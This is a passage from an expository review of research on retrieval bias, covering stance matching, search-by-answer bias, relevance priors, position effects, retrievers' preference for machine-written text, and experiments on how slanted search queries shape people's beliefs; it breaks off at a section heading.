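This doesn't mean that vocabulary hardly matters, since the scores did not predict even BM25's gap (p = 0.56), and BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Also, α describes pairs with equal sums, which are less typical of the data. Few pairs had equal sums, and the average difference was 28, with a standard deviation of 26.

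The control made more difference on Reddit, where the two groups' vocabularies differ more. Tang and colleagues applied it to the relevant articles in the top ten and to all articles in the top 20. An asterisk marks gaps that remained significant after the control (p < 0.05).

| Retriever | Gap, relevant articles (95% interval) | After control | Gap, all articles | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
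| BGE-large | 0.109 (0.028 to 0.193) | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.007 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.069 (−0.002 to 0.139) | 0.017 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 0.186 (0.079 to 0.297) | 0.148* | 0.039 | 0.022* |
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 0.103 (0.037 to 0.176) | 0.061 | 0.048 | 0.033* |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 0.136 (0.064 to 0.205) | 0.106* | 0.062 | 0.036* |
| BM25 | 0.195 (0.062 to 0.323) | 0.138 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

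The gaps for BGE and Qwen3 lost significance in both analyses, while Octen's lost it only for the relevant articles. The gaps for Nemotron and OpenAI's model remained significant in both. A gap can lose significance without disappearing. Octen's was still 0.061, more than half its original size, but was not distinguishable from zero in the smaller sample. On Reddit, the word scores also reflect the subjects each group asks about, so the control removes some differences in topic as well as in loaded language.

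Tang and colleagues also tested whether the dense retrievers represent a query's political side. They trained probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to label the paired queries as left or right from the vectors inside the four open models. The probes had an average F1 score of about 85%. F1 combines the share of a class that a classifier finds with the share of its labels that are correct, and guessing would score about 50% here. In every model except BGE, the probes also did better at most layers than probes that used only the vectors of individual words, before the network had combined them, so some of the political information in those models comes from how the words combine.

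Document embeddings also contain information about which side a text takes. In *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write eight articles for each of about 4,000 debate questions, four per side. For each question, they found the direction in which the eight articles' embeddings varied most and used it to split the articles into two groups. On average across 124 embedding models, this put 86% of articles with their own side. A random split would score about 64%, because the groups are matched to the sides in whichever way scores higher. The largest difference among the embeddings of a question's articles is therefore often the side they argue. However, articles written to argue one side are probably easier to separate than news reports, and a retriever can represent a query's side without using it to rank documents.

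### Replacing a claim with its opposite

Researchers don't need publisher labels if they can check what each retrieved passage argues. *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives* (Chen and Choi, 2024) does this for a benchmark called BERDS, which contains 3,208 contentious questions. Some come from the debate website Kialo and some from US opinion surveys. GPT-4 generated the rest from Arguana, a dataset of arguments and counterarguments. Most questions come with two opposing statements, but some have more than two possible answers, so the average is 2.3 statements per question.

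Because the benchmark has no list of correct documents, a language model checks whether each 100-word passage that a retriever returns supports each statement. Chen and Choi trained Mistral-7B to do this, using GPT-4's labels as examples. The trained model agreed with human labels 87.6% of the time, about as often as a second person did (85.2%).

To test for stance matching, Chen and Choi used the statements themselves as queries. One query might be "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" and the other "ChatGPT will do more good than harm". They measured the lean of the top five Wikipedia passages as

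Δ = (p − n) / p

where p is the percentage of passages that support the original claim and n is the percentage that oppose it. For every retriever, including BM25, Δ rose when the query was the supporting statement and fell when it was the opposing one. Chen and Choi call this retriever sycophancy, by analogy with language models that tell people what they want to hear.

Both queries are run on the same collection, so a surplus of documents on one side can't explain the change. This makes the test good evidence of stance matching, even though Wikipedia isn't balanced the way Tang and colleagues' news collection is. Searches of two web collections showed the same pattern, except with DPR, which rarely found relevant web passages.

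The size of the effect is hard to judge because Chen and Choi present the shifts in a chart and Δ is asymmetric. If 30% of passages support the claim and 20% oppose it, Δ is 0.33, but if the percentages are reversed, Δ is −0.5.

Longer queries also change the results, though not necessarily because of their stance. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had a language model write passages supporting and refuting each of 500 claims, then used the passages to search for evidence. Their system retrieved documents with BM25 and reordered them with embeddings. The supporting and refuting searches had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.42, meaning that 42% of the documents found by either search appeared in both. If the two lists are the same length, each shares about 59% of its documents with the other.

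Bakke and Heggelund measured overlap, not whether the evidence supported or opposed the claim. The generated passages also differed in their details. One passage supporting a claim about Sean Connery and Apple mentions a biography and the Apple II computer, and these details could change which documents the retriever returns regardless of the passage's position.

### Queries that do not request a side

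A retriever may also favor one side when the person hasn't asked for it. Zhao and colleagues tested this with PIR, a benchmark that includes 2,773 short debate arguments, with equal numbers for and against. Each query stated a claim without asking for a side. The table shows, for each system, the share of relevant retrieved documents that supported the claim.

| Retriever | Supporting documents |
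|---|---|
| DPR | 55.5% |
| BM25 | 55.6% |
| SimCSE, trained on labeled sentence pairs | 58.8% |
| SimCSE, trained without labels | 59.2% |
| Contriever | 66.1% |

All five systems favored the supporting side, but Zhao and colleagues used the claims only in their original form, so the design can't separate stance matching from fixed skew. Searching for the opposite claim would distinguish the two. If a system had a supporting share of 59% for the original claim, and the share for that same side stayed at 59% for the opposite claim, the preference would be entirely fixed skew. If the share fell to 41%, the preference would be entirely stance matching, and at 50% the two would contribute equally.

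The same benchmark has a news test whose queries name only a topic, such as terrorism. These queries state no position for a document to agree with, so the test comes closer to isolating fixed skew, although the name of a topic can be more typical of one side's coverage. The collection contained equal numbers of left-leaning, center and right-leaning articles. Right-leaning articles made up 38% to 44% of the successful results from the five retrievers above, and left-leaning ones made up 26% to 32%.

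Chen and Choi also found a preference for supporting documents when they searched with the original BERDS questions. When only one side appeared in the top five, it was usually the one that answered yes. Stance matching could plausibly explain at least part of this preference, since the retrievers responded to the statements' stance in the other test and a question such as "Will ChatGPT do more harm than good?" contains the same words as the supporting statement. But the collections may contain more supporting passages, and the model that judges the passages may recognize agreement with a positive statement more easily than agreement with a negated one.

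*Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (2021) searched Wikipedia for evidence to fact-check claims, using the claims as queries. The document search missed refuting evidence 147 times and supporting evidence 82 times, so it was less dependable for false claims. The difference isn't necessarily due to stance, because false claims can mention the wrong person or place, which may lead the search to the wrong page.

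### Collections that contain both sides

Search results can omit one side of a question because the collection has no documents on it. To test for this, Chen and Choi combined the top 100 passages from four retrievers and counted the questions for which every side appeared at least once. They did this for Wikipedia, Sphere (a web collection of 906 million passages), and collections built from Google results for each question.

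| Collection | Every side in the best retriever's top five | Every side in the combined results |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 17.9% | 62.7% |
| Sphere | 39.5% | 89.2% |
| Google results | 35.4% | 81.0% |

For most questions, the web collections contained passages on every side, but even the best retriever usually failed to cover every side in its top five. The combined figures may be somewhat too high because they draw on as many as 400 passages per question, and one mistaken judgment can be enough to count a side as present. Still, Contriever alone found every side within its top 100 passages for 83.1% of questions in Sphere, and for those questions it needed an average of 17.8 passages.

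Some lists of five would be one-sided by chance. Each Arguana question has two sides, and an average of 2.9 of Contriever's top five passages from Sphere supported one side or the other. If each of those passages were equally likely to support either side, a list with n of them would miss a side with probability 2^(1−n), which is 50% for two passages and 6% for five. Both sides would then appear for about 45% of questions, even if the relevant passages were distributed among the questions in the least favorable way. Both sides actually appeared for 38% of questions.

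The results are therefore more one-sided than coin tosses would produce. Part of the reason may be that the collection holds far more passages on one side of some questions, so the imbalance in the results doesn't show that the retriever favors the query's side.

### Whether agreement is simply relevance

One objection is that a retriever that matches the query's side is only returning relevant documents. Someone who asks what a higher minimum wage would cost small businesses presumably wants to read about those costs. An article about them answers the question better than one about poverty, and may be more likely to come from a right-leaning outlet.

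The objection is probably correct for some of Tang and colleagues' pairs. The two economic queries call for different information, one about benefits and the other about costs. The objection is less convincing for the fairness pair. Both queries are yes-or-no questions, one about whether the wage increase is a fair way to reduce inequality and the other about whether it distributes job losses unfairly. An article that answers no can be just as relevant as one that answers yes, and may be more useful to someone who expected a yes.

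On Reddit, the gap between agreeing and opposing articles remained after filtering for those that both judges considered relevant, so it can't be due only to opposing articles being off topic. But the judges could only choose between relevant and not relevant, so an article on the query's side might still have answered the question more fully, and a good retriever should then rank it higher.

Documents that are relevant to a query's wording may not be useful to the person who wrote it. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) argues that similarity is not enough when queries reflect people's biases, because retrieval can then reinforce errors instead of correcting them. Someone who searches for "ChatGPT will do more harm than good" to collect arguments for an essay needs supporting passages, but someone who uses the same query to check whether the claim is true needs opposing passages too. A retriever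 that ranks by similarity to the query gives both people the same list.

A better test would have people grade how well each article answers each query, without knowing who published it. Researchers could then compare articles that have the same grade but take different sides. If the retriever still ranked those on the query's side higher, relevance couldn't explain the difference. Until someone runs such a test, it is unknown how much of the shift relevance explains. The answer would affect whether the shift counts as a fault, but readers would get fewer opposing articles either way.

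### Whether embeddings are responsible

BM25's paired gap of 0.043 was almost as large as that of OpenAI's model and larger than those of the four open dense retrievers, which ranged from 0.023 to 0.027. Switching from keyword search to embeddings therefore doesn't necessarily increase stance matching, and may reduce it with some models. The comparison is rough because each system's average covers a different set of pairs, but it gives no reason to think the problem is specific to semantic search.

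Embeddings may still contribute to the dense retrievers' results, because two methods can produce similar gaps in different ways. BM25 responds only to the query's words, whereas a dense retriever might also respond to the meaning of the whole sentence.

There is evidence that retrievers favor documents both for shared wording and for other reasons. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found that dense retrievers favor documents that match the query literally, so they probably share some of BM25's sensitivity to vocabulary. Avigad and colleagues found that retrievers preferred some passages over others that were identical except for the answer they named. The question doesn't contain either answer, so word matching can't explain those preferences.

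Tang and colleagues argue that the dense retrievers' political gaps don't require exact word matches, because those gaps persisted across the full Reddit results while BM25's disappeared. But BM25's gap disappeared because most of its results were off topic, which weakens this evidence. Among relevant articles, BM25 had the largest gap of all the retrievers.

A cleaner test would repeat Chen and Choi's test using only pairs like the two ChatGPT statements in BERDS, which contain exactly the same words. BM25 returns the same results for both statements, so any difference in a dense retriever's results must come from how its embedding represents word order. This would measure the stance matching that embeddings can produce without any difference in vocabulary.

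## Preferences a retriever learns in training

Any stance matching that embeddings produce beyond what shared vocabulary causes must come from training. Most dense retrievers are trained in two rounds. First, a language model, often called the backbone, learns to predict words in large amounts of general text. Developers then train it on the pairs of questions and passages described earlier. Each round can make the retriever favor certain documents for reasons that have little to do with what the user asked.

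### Searching for the expected answer

In the first round of training, the model learns many facts, which can lead to the search-by-answer bias mentioned earlier, a preference for passages that name the answer the model has already learned. To measure this bias, Avigad and colleagues took facts from LAMA/TREx, a dataset that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. One fact has Mukul Roy as the subject, country of citizenship as the relation and India as the object. The subject and relation give the query, "What is the country of citizenship of Mukul Roy?", and the object is the expected answer. For each fact, they also drew an alternative answer of the same type, in this case Bulgaria.

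They then measured how strongly the model expects India. A language model has a final component that turns its internal vector into a probability for each possible word. Retrieval doesn't need this component, but Avigad and colleagues reattached it to each trained retriever and had it complete the sentence "Mukul Roy is a citizen of". The score is

x = log p(India) − log p(Bulgaria)

If the model gives India a probability of 20% and Bulgaria 1% before any passages are involved, x is log 20, or about 3.0. For each retriever, the researchers sampled 1,000 facts for which x was positive.

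The first test compares "Mukul Roy has citizenship in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". These passages differ only in the answer, so a retriever that matched just the subject and relation would favor neither. The harder test puts the expected answer in a passage about something else, comparing "Mukul Roy died in India" with "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria". Only the second is about citizenship, so a retriever that ranks passages by relevance to the question should always rank it first. In both tests, a positive correlation means that the passage with the expected answer tends to score higher relative to the other passage when x is larger.

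| Retriever | Same relation: correlation with x | Expected answer ranked first | Wrong relation: correlation with x | Wrong-relation passage ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 0.21 | 62.5% | 0.19 | 36.6% |
| Spider | 0.29 | 66.9% | 0.22 | 40.6% |
| Spider-NQ | 0.41 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 42.5% |
| Spider-Trivia | 0.48 | 75.5% | 0.26 | 39.8% |
| Contriever | 0.29 | 72.3% | 0.13 | 38.2% |
| E5-large | 0.45 | 91.5% | 0.30 | 56.5% |
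| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 0.52 | 90.9% | 0.28 | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.47 | 94.6% | 0.29 | 65.0% |

All 16 correlations are positive. India is the true answer, so ranking it first is not a mistake in itself. But the preference is strongest where the model is most confident. Qwen3-Embedding-8B put the expected answer first for 90.2% of the facts in the lower half of x and 99.0% of those in the upper half.

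The failure rates in the harder test depend heavily on which relation replaces the right one. When the question was which country something belongs to, one replacement passage gave the country of its headquarters, which nearly answers the question. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the wrong-relation passage first for 97.7% of the country questions and for none of the questions about diplomatic relations. The correlations are more informative than the rates, and they usually stay positive when each relation is examined separately. Among combinations of relation and retriever with at least 30 examples, 84 of 91 had a positive correlation in the first test and 75 of 91 in the second.

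Retrieval training doesn't seem to create this bias. When Avigad and colleagues computed x from the backbone before retrieval training, x still predicted the trained retriever's preferences in every case, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.60 in the first test and 0.19 to 0.31 in the second. However, x may capture a looser association than a stored fact. A model trained on no text about Mukul Roy could still predict India from his name, and the same association could bring the two closer together in the embedding.

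Single sentences built from templates are also much simpler than real documents, which are longer and mention many people and places. The main tests exclude answers longer than one token (a word or part of a word). They include only facts for which x is positive, so the percentages don't describe questions in general.

A further test used ordinary passages and questions from QAMPARI, a dataset in which each question has several correct answers. For each retriever, Avigad and colleagues picked questions for which one correct answer was among the model's top five predicted words and others ranked below 20th. All the retrievers tended to rank passages supporting the top-five answer higher. This shows that the pattern also occurs outside templates and can push down equally correct answers. The test is weaker evidence about the cause, though, because well-known answers probably have more and better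 passages written about them.

### A fact that has changed

The bias should do the most harm when the expected answer is out of date. Thomas Tuchel coached the football club Paris Saint-Germain from 2018 to 2020. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the language model Llama-2 still outputs his name when asked who coaches the club in 2026. The paper gives Luis Enrique as the correct answer.

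A retriever built on Llama-2 might search 100 articles naming Tuchel as the coach and 100 naming Luis Enrique. The remaining numbers in this example are invented. If the model gives Tuchel a probability of 30% and Luis Enrique 2%, x is log 15, or about 2.7. If each unit of x adds 0.01 to the similarity score of an article naming the expected answer, the Tuchel articles get a bonus of 0.027. That is about half a standard deviation if scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.05. In the earlier table of hypothetical bonuses, a bonus of that size gave the favored group 74% of the top 5% of results. About seven of the top ten articles would therefore name Tuchel, who left years ago.

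Avigad and colleagues argue that search-by-answer bias can bring up stale answers like this, but they didn't test facts that had changed. They also point out that the bias helps most when the model already knows the answer, which is when retrieval is least needed.

The wording of the articles may not reveal which answer is current. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) presents tests in which the old and new versions of a fact are identical except for the changed value, so the only clue is the order in which the system stored them. It also reports that removing labels such as "outdated" from an earlier benchmark lowered the accuracy of the comparison systems by up to 14 points. News articles usually have dates, which a search system can use, but cosine similarity doesn't compare them.

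Training the backbone on newer text may not fully solve the problem. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) found that four language models sometimes preferred an older fact even though they could produce the newer one when the prompt included a time cue. A retriever built on such a model could therefore favor the outdated answer despite having learned the current one.

### Documents that resemble past right answers

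The second round of training uses passages labeled as relevant to specific questions. People can label only a small part of any large collection, and the passages they label tend to be of certain kinds. *Do Neural Retrievers Prefer Certain Documents?* (Valentini, Altszyler and Fajcik, 2026) investigates whether retrievers learn to favor those kinds of passages whatever the query. The paper calls this preference a relevance prior, meaning the probability that a document would be labeled relevant, judged from the document alone.

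To detect it, they took the retriever BGE and left its document embeddings unchanged. They then trained a simple classifier to separate passages that BGE's training data marked as right from those it marked as wrong:

prior(d) = σ(w · v + b)

Here v is the document's embedding, w and b are numbers the classifier learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. The classifier never receives a query, so it can succeed only if relevant documents have something in common besides matching their queries.

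On new documents, the prior was often higher for relevant documents than for unlabeled ones. In a random pair with one of each, the relevant document had the higher prior about 93% of the time on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, 84% on the Wikipedia dataset MIRACL and 76% on Natural Questions, which uses Google searches, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was only 55% on LoTTE, a set of forum answers, and close to chance on two scientific datasets.

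How people built these datasets probably explains much of this. FEVER's claims came from frequently visited Wikipedia articles, and MIRACL's questions came from the first 100 words of articles. Relevant documents therefore tend to be clear introductions to well-known subjects. A language model that compared high-prior and low-prior documents described a similar difference on LoTTE, where answers that explain a concept had high priors and step-by-step instructions had low ones.

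A prior matters to users if it makes relevant documents harder to find. Valentini and colleagues measured how easily a retriever finds a document by averaging over the queries for which the document is relevant:

findability(d) = average of 1 / rank

A document's findability is the average of 1/rank across queries, with any rank below 100th counted as zero. A document ranked first for one query, fourth for another and 150th for a third has a findability of (1 + 0.25 + 0) / 3, or about 0.42. In most of the 11 datasets, documents with low priors had lower findability in all three dense retrievers tested, even though every document counted was relevant. BM25 showed no consistent pattern.

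This could happen without the prior causing it, for example if documents with high priors are longer or contain more names. The researchers therefore matched Wikipedia paragraphs from the top and bottom tenths of the prior on ten features, including length, vocabulary and the density of names. One match paired an article on Britain's National Railway Museum with one on a historic store building in Iowa. A language model then wrote four queries for each document. Dense retrievers still found the high-prior documents more easily, while BM25 showed a much smaller gap. The queries are a weakness of this test. One for the Iowa building asks how communities rebuild commercial areas after disasters, which many other documents could answer better.

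A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence of cause. Valentini and colleagues added the meaningless string "[X]" to the start of 90% of the relevant training documents and 10% of the unlabeled ones, then trained two small retrievers. In the test data, half of the relevant documents had the string, so it was no longer a clue to relevance. The retrievers still had more trouble finding documents without it. This difference did not appear when the string was equally common in both groups during training.

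The priors in real models may come partly from sources other than retrieval training. BGE's embeddings separated relevant from unlabeled documents better than its backbone's did on eight of ten datasets, but the backbone already contained some of the signal. BGE's developers also trained it on tasks other than retrieval, so the comparison doesn't show that relevance labels caused the improvement.

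### Short, early and literal matches

A retriever's scores also depend on where and how a document mentions a fact. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* measured this with 250 simple questions per test, changing one feature of a document at a time. The retrievers scored a sentence containing the answer higher on its own than when the rest of its article followed it. They also scored a document higher when that sentence came first than when it came later, and when the document used the same form of a name as the query. For example, a question about "Seyhun" matched a passage about "Seyhun" better than one that called the same person "Houshang Seyhoun".

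Together, these preferences can lead a retriever to choose a document without the answer over one that contains it. The researchers wrote short decoys that repeated the name in the question but didn't contain the answer, and compared them with documents that had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. The best of the eight systems, ReasonIR-8B, chose the document with the answer 8.0% of the time, and the other seven did so less often. These documents were designed to make retrievers fail, so the result is weak evidence of how often they fail in ordinary searches.

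The preference for early information could matter when people search for disputed topics. A news article may open with a claim that the minimum wage destroys jobs and only quote economists who disagree in its last paragraphs. If the embedding mostly reflects the opening, the retriever will score this balanced article much like a one-sided one.

Training data can reverse this preference, which might seem to come from the way a network reads text. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) trained four versions of each of eight language models of varied design on Wikipedia articles. One version was trained on examples with the answer always at the beginning of the text, one with it always in the middle, one with it always at the end, and the fourth on an even mixture. Each training set had about 41,000 examples and the same range of document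 lengths.

All eight models came to favor the position used in their training. For example, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 out of 1 on questions answered near the start of a passage when trained on beginnings, and 0.415 when trained on endings. On questions answered late in a passage, it scored 0.407 when trained on beginnings and 0.702 when trained on endings. Before this training, some models slightly favored the beginning of a document and others the end, so the new data could overcome an existing tendency.

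On one test, the even mixture reduced the relative gap between each model's best and worst positions by 57% to 87% compared with the model's most lopsided version, and overall accuracy stayed competitive. But on FEVER, where the evidence is usually near the start, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491 and those trained on the mixture averaged 0.357. Training on biased data can therefore raise scores on a benchmark with the same bias. The same could happen with stance if most passages a benchmark counts as correct agree with their queries.

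### Text written by language models

Several studies have found that dense retrievers rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) checked whether this preference exists before retrievers learn from relevance labels. The experiment searched a collection containing both human passages and Llama-2 rewrites of them.

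Contriever, a retriever trained without labels, initially favored human-written passages. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its first result was a relevant human-written passage for 27.7% of queries and a relevant machine-written one for 22.7%. After training on MS MARCO, a large set of search queries with labeled passages, the figures were 24.0% and 31.0%. Training on human-written passages from Natural Questions had the opposite effect, with figures of 41.7% for human-written passages and 14.6% for machine-written ones on that dataset.

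In Xion and Nejdl's tests, training on MS MARCO made a preference for machine-written text more common but not always stronger. Across four retrievers and two datasets, the number of cases in which machine-written text led at the top rank rose from four to seven out of eight. But in three of the four cases where it already led, the training reduced or reversed its lead. These results are more mixed than Xion and Nejdl's conclusion that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings toward machine-written text.

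Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, offer an explanation for retrievers' preference for machine-written text. Labeled passages in MS MARCO and machine-written passages are both more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection. A retriever can lower its training loss by giving predictable passages higher scores, and this preference carries over to machine-written text. Predictability can only be a small part of the explanation, since its correlation with retrieval scores was no stronger than −0.033. Xion and Nejdl also found that retrievers preferred the more predictable passage only about half the time.

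Experiments that vary the wrong passages used in training provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues trained retrievers on MS MARCO and measured the share of human-written text near the top minus the share of machine-written text, giving more weight to higher ranks. A negative score therefore means that the retriever favored machine-written text. The average score was −0.023 when the wrong passages were right answers to other queries, and so came from the same pool as the right ones. It fell to −0.097 with the addition of a hard negative from the wider collection, and to −0.109 with only hard negatives. Hard negatives improved retrieval, but they also gave the model more differences between right and wrong passages that it could learn but that were unrelated to the question.

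### How stance effects could arise

These studies show that training can turn almost any regular difference between right and wrong passages, even a meaningless string, into a preference. None of them measured stance. Their results make it more plausible that training pairs could teach a retriever to favor agreement, but they aren't evidence that the right passages in those pairs usually agree with the question.

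Most of the preferences described here could produce only fixed skew, because a document's length, style and prior stay the same whichever side the query takes. Suppose economists who expect job losses write long explanatory overviews, while workers who dispute this post short personal accounts. A retriever that favors overviews will favor the economists' documents for both sides' queries.

Stance matching requires a preference that depends on the query and the document together, such as literal matching. Search-by-answer bias might be another such preference, because a language model's predictions depend partly on the question's wording. "Why does raising the minimum wage destroy jobs?" may lead the model to predict an answer about losses, while a neutral question may not. Researchers could test this with Avigad and colleagues' method by calculating x for "losses" and "gains" under each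 wording, then checking whether the retrieval scores change in the same direction as x.

Some training data may reward agreement more directly. BGE's training data includes about 252,000 right passages from natural language inference datasets and 4,000 from ArguAna, according to Valentini and colleagues. In natural language inference, developers usually treat a sentence that follows from the query as right and one that contradicts it as wrong. In ArguAna, the right passage is a counterargument. Across these two sources, right passages that agree with the query therefore outnumber those that oppose it by about 63 to 1.

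It isn't clear whether this imbalance makes a retriever favor agreement. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the version of SimCSE trained on labeled inference pairs favored supporting documents no more than the version trained without them, though one pair of models is too few to settle the question.

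## How people's beliefs shape their queries and what search engines return

A search engine can confirm a person's belief through stance matching only if the query reflects that belief. In tests of retrievers, researchers deliberately write queries that do. Only a minority of the queries people write themselves are slanted, but reading the results of a slanted query can change what someone believes.

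### How often beliefs get into queries

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. Leung and Urminsky use "narrow search effect" to mean that people word a search in line with what they already believe, the search engine returns results that fit the wording, and people's beliefs then change less than they would after a broader search.

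In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote search terms to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypotheses rated the direction of each term on a scale from 1 to 7, for example from health risks to health benefits. A term counted as slanted if its rating was above or below the midpoint. The last two columns of the table come from experiments that randomly assigned other participants to opposing searches.

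| Topic | Slanted search terms | Correlation with prior belief | Effect of Google results (d) | Effect of ChatGPT answers (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Coronavirus and the economy | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
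| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

Most people wrote neutral search terms. On all six topics, people who believed more strongly in one side tended to write terms that leaned toward it, but the correlations were weak. Even for the largest, 0.24, prior belief accounts for about 6% of the variation in how the terms leaned.

The correlation was higher, at 0.34, among 713 other participants who each named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the search to confirm what they believed, and excluding that 8% still left a correlation of 0.31. Most of the slant therefore seems unintentional, if people report their motives accurately.

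Leung and Urminsky collected 73 caffeine-related terms that people enter into Google at least 1,000 times a month and found that 26% were slanted. They also found that after the November 2020 US election, states with a higher Republican vote share had relatively more searches for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for "Biden won" or "Biden win" (r = 0.53). These are state averages, so it's unclear from them whether Trump voters made the searches.

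### From slanted results to changed beliefs

To measure how search results affect beliefs, Leung and Urminsky assigned search terms at random, so that the groups would start with similar beliefs. Across six studies, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposing terms, such as "Nuclear energy is good" and "Nuclear energy is bad", and then rated their beliefs. On every topic, the groups' beliefs differed in the direction of their assigned terms. The table gives the difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

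Leung and Urminsky tested whether participants had guessed which answer the researchers expected. They told 251 people that they were looking at results for caffeine's benefits, its risks or both, but showed everyone the same page. Beliefs did not differ between the groups (p = 0.52), so the effect comes from the search results and not from the wording of the assigned term.

AI answers had similar effects. Another 774 people read ChatGPT's answers to the opposing terms, written when it ran GPT-3.5. On three of four topics, the effect was about half a standard deviation, even though the answers acknowledged the other side. For caffeine, the paper reports an effect of 0.1 with a p-value below 0.001, but an effect that small would not produce that p-value with so few people.

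Another study let people choose a food or drink and write a search about it, then secretly replaced their search with one for the item's health benefits or health risks. Afterward, people rated the item as healthier on average if the replacement search was about benefits (4.30) than if it was about risks (3.62). The reported effect size of 1.97 looks wrong, since the test statistic implies about 0.35.

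Slanted searches can also influence choices. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those assigned to search for caffeine's benefits took home a caffeinated energy drink instead of a decaffeinated one, compared with 36% of those assigned to search for its risks.

People who read about caffeine's benefits can reasonably come to think better of it, but they may not realize how different the search results would have been if they had searched for its risks instead.

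These experiments gave everyone a slanted search, but most people write neutral search terms, so the experiments overstate the effect of ordinary searching. In a more realistic study, 751 people rated their beliefs about caffeine and wrote a search term. Half then searched with their own term, and half with "caffeine health benefits and risks". For each point of difference in prior beliefs, beliefs afterward differed by 0.64 points among people who used their own terms and 0.55 among those who used the balanced term.

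The direction of the search term accounted for 0.045 of the 0.64, or about 7%. Slanted queries helped preserve people's beliefs, but most of the persistence had other causes. People may have already known a fair amount about caffeine, or found the results unconvincing.

### Prompts, second searches and broader results

In a study of 130 people, making a second search did not weaken the link between people's beliefs before and after searching. The correlation was 0.73 for those who searched again and 0.58 for those who searched only once. The difference was not significant, and the study was small.

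Leung and Urminsky found that asking people to consider the opposite search removed about half of the effect of search terms on beliefs. They assigned 431 people to search for caffeine's benefits or its risks and asked how their beliefs might have differed with the other term. The two groups' beliefs differed by 1.67 points when the question came after the search and the belief ratings, and by 0.87 points when it came before the search. A search engine would have to interrupt people to ask this question.

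The remaining studies changed the results instead. Participants used a custom search engine or chatbot and did not know that some of them were getting broader results than their queries would normally return.

- On caffeine, 333 people saw results for their own term, for benefits, for risks or for both. Beliefs were most positive after the benefits results and most negative after the risks results or people's own. The results for both fell in between.
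- On how thinking ability changes with age, 770 people saw results for their own term or a mixture covering both sides. Average beliefs were 3.28 and 3.88, where higher numbers are more favorable to older people.
- On caffeine again, 193 people saw results for their own term, or a list that alternated between those and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The averages were 4.22 and 4.72.
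- On age again, 793 people asked a chatbot that gave either the most relevant answer or a balanced one of about the same length. The averages were 3.40 and 3.98.

Participants didn't rate the broader results as significantly less useful or relevant. In a separate survey of 101 people, 84% were interested in a "Search Broadly" button.

Broader results made beliefs more positive on average, probably because people's own searches returned mostly negative material, as Leung and Urminsky found for common caffeine searches on Google. But a change in the average doesn't mean that people who disagreed came closer together, or that anyone's beliefs became more accurate. The 751-person study provides better evidence of convergence, though the effect was modest.

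The studies also used topics on which many people can be persuaded. Leung and Urminsky expect smaller effects where people hold strong political views. They also warn that broader results can expose some people to more misinformation when one side of a question is false.

### What people expect to find

People can also search too narrowly because they don't know what is available. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked 362 residents of New York and New Jersey to choose a live event from a catalog of about 4,000. Some participants had a chance to win a ticket to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to search carefully. One group used menus and a keyword box, another used an AI chat, and a third had both. The chat used embeddings to find the events closest to each request.

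People who had only the chat searched an average of 1.10 of the three categories (music, sports, and arts and theater), compared with 1.87 for people with menus and 1.62 for people with both. They also made more requests for things the catalog didn't contain, an average of 1.17 per person, compared with 0.60 for people with menus and 0.36 for people with both. One person asked for "food related events", which the menu would have shown weren't available. In simulations, the three interfaces returned consistent listings for more than 95% of queries, so the differences came mainly from what people asked for.

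The chat group valued their chosen events at $24.97 on average, the menu group at $27.93 and the group with both at $30.44. Only the difference between the chat group and the group with both was statistically significant. The chat did worse mainly among people with no particular event in mind, who valued their choices about $16 less with the chat than with the menus. Using a newer language model for the chat made no significant difference.

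Allu and Kagan call this an echo chamber because the chat returns the kinds of events people already had in mind. People were randomly assigned to an interface, so the experiment shows that the interface changed how broadly they searched. It doesn't show that searching more broadly made them value their choices more, since people who explore more may also be more interested in events. Exploring is also easier with a menu, where people can open a new category with one click.

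This effect doesn't require the retriever to favor documents that share the query's stance, because the belief here is about what exists rather than which side is right. The same could happen with a disputed question. Someone who has never heard that a higher minimum wage may reduce staff turnover is unlikely to search for it, so even a retriever with no preference between sides may return nothing about it.

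### Suggestions and headlines

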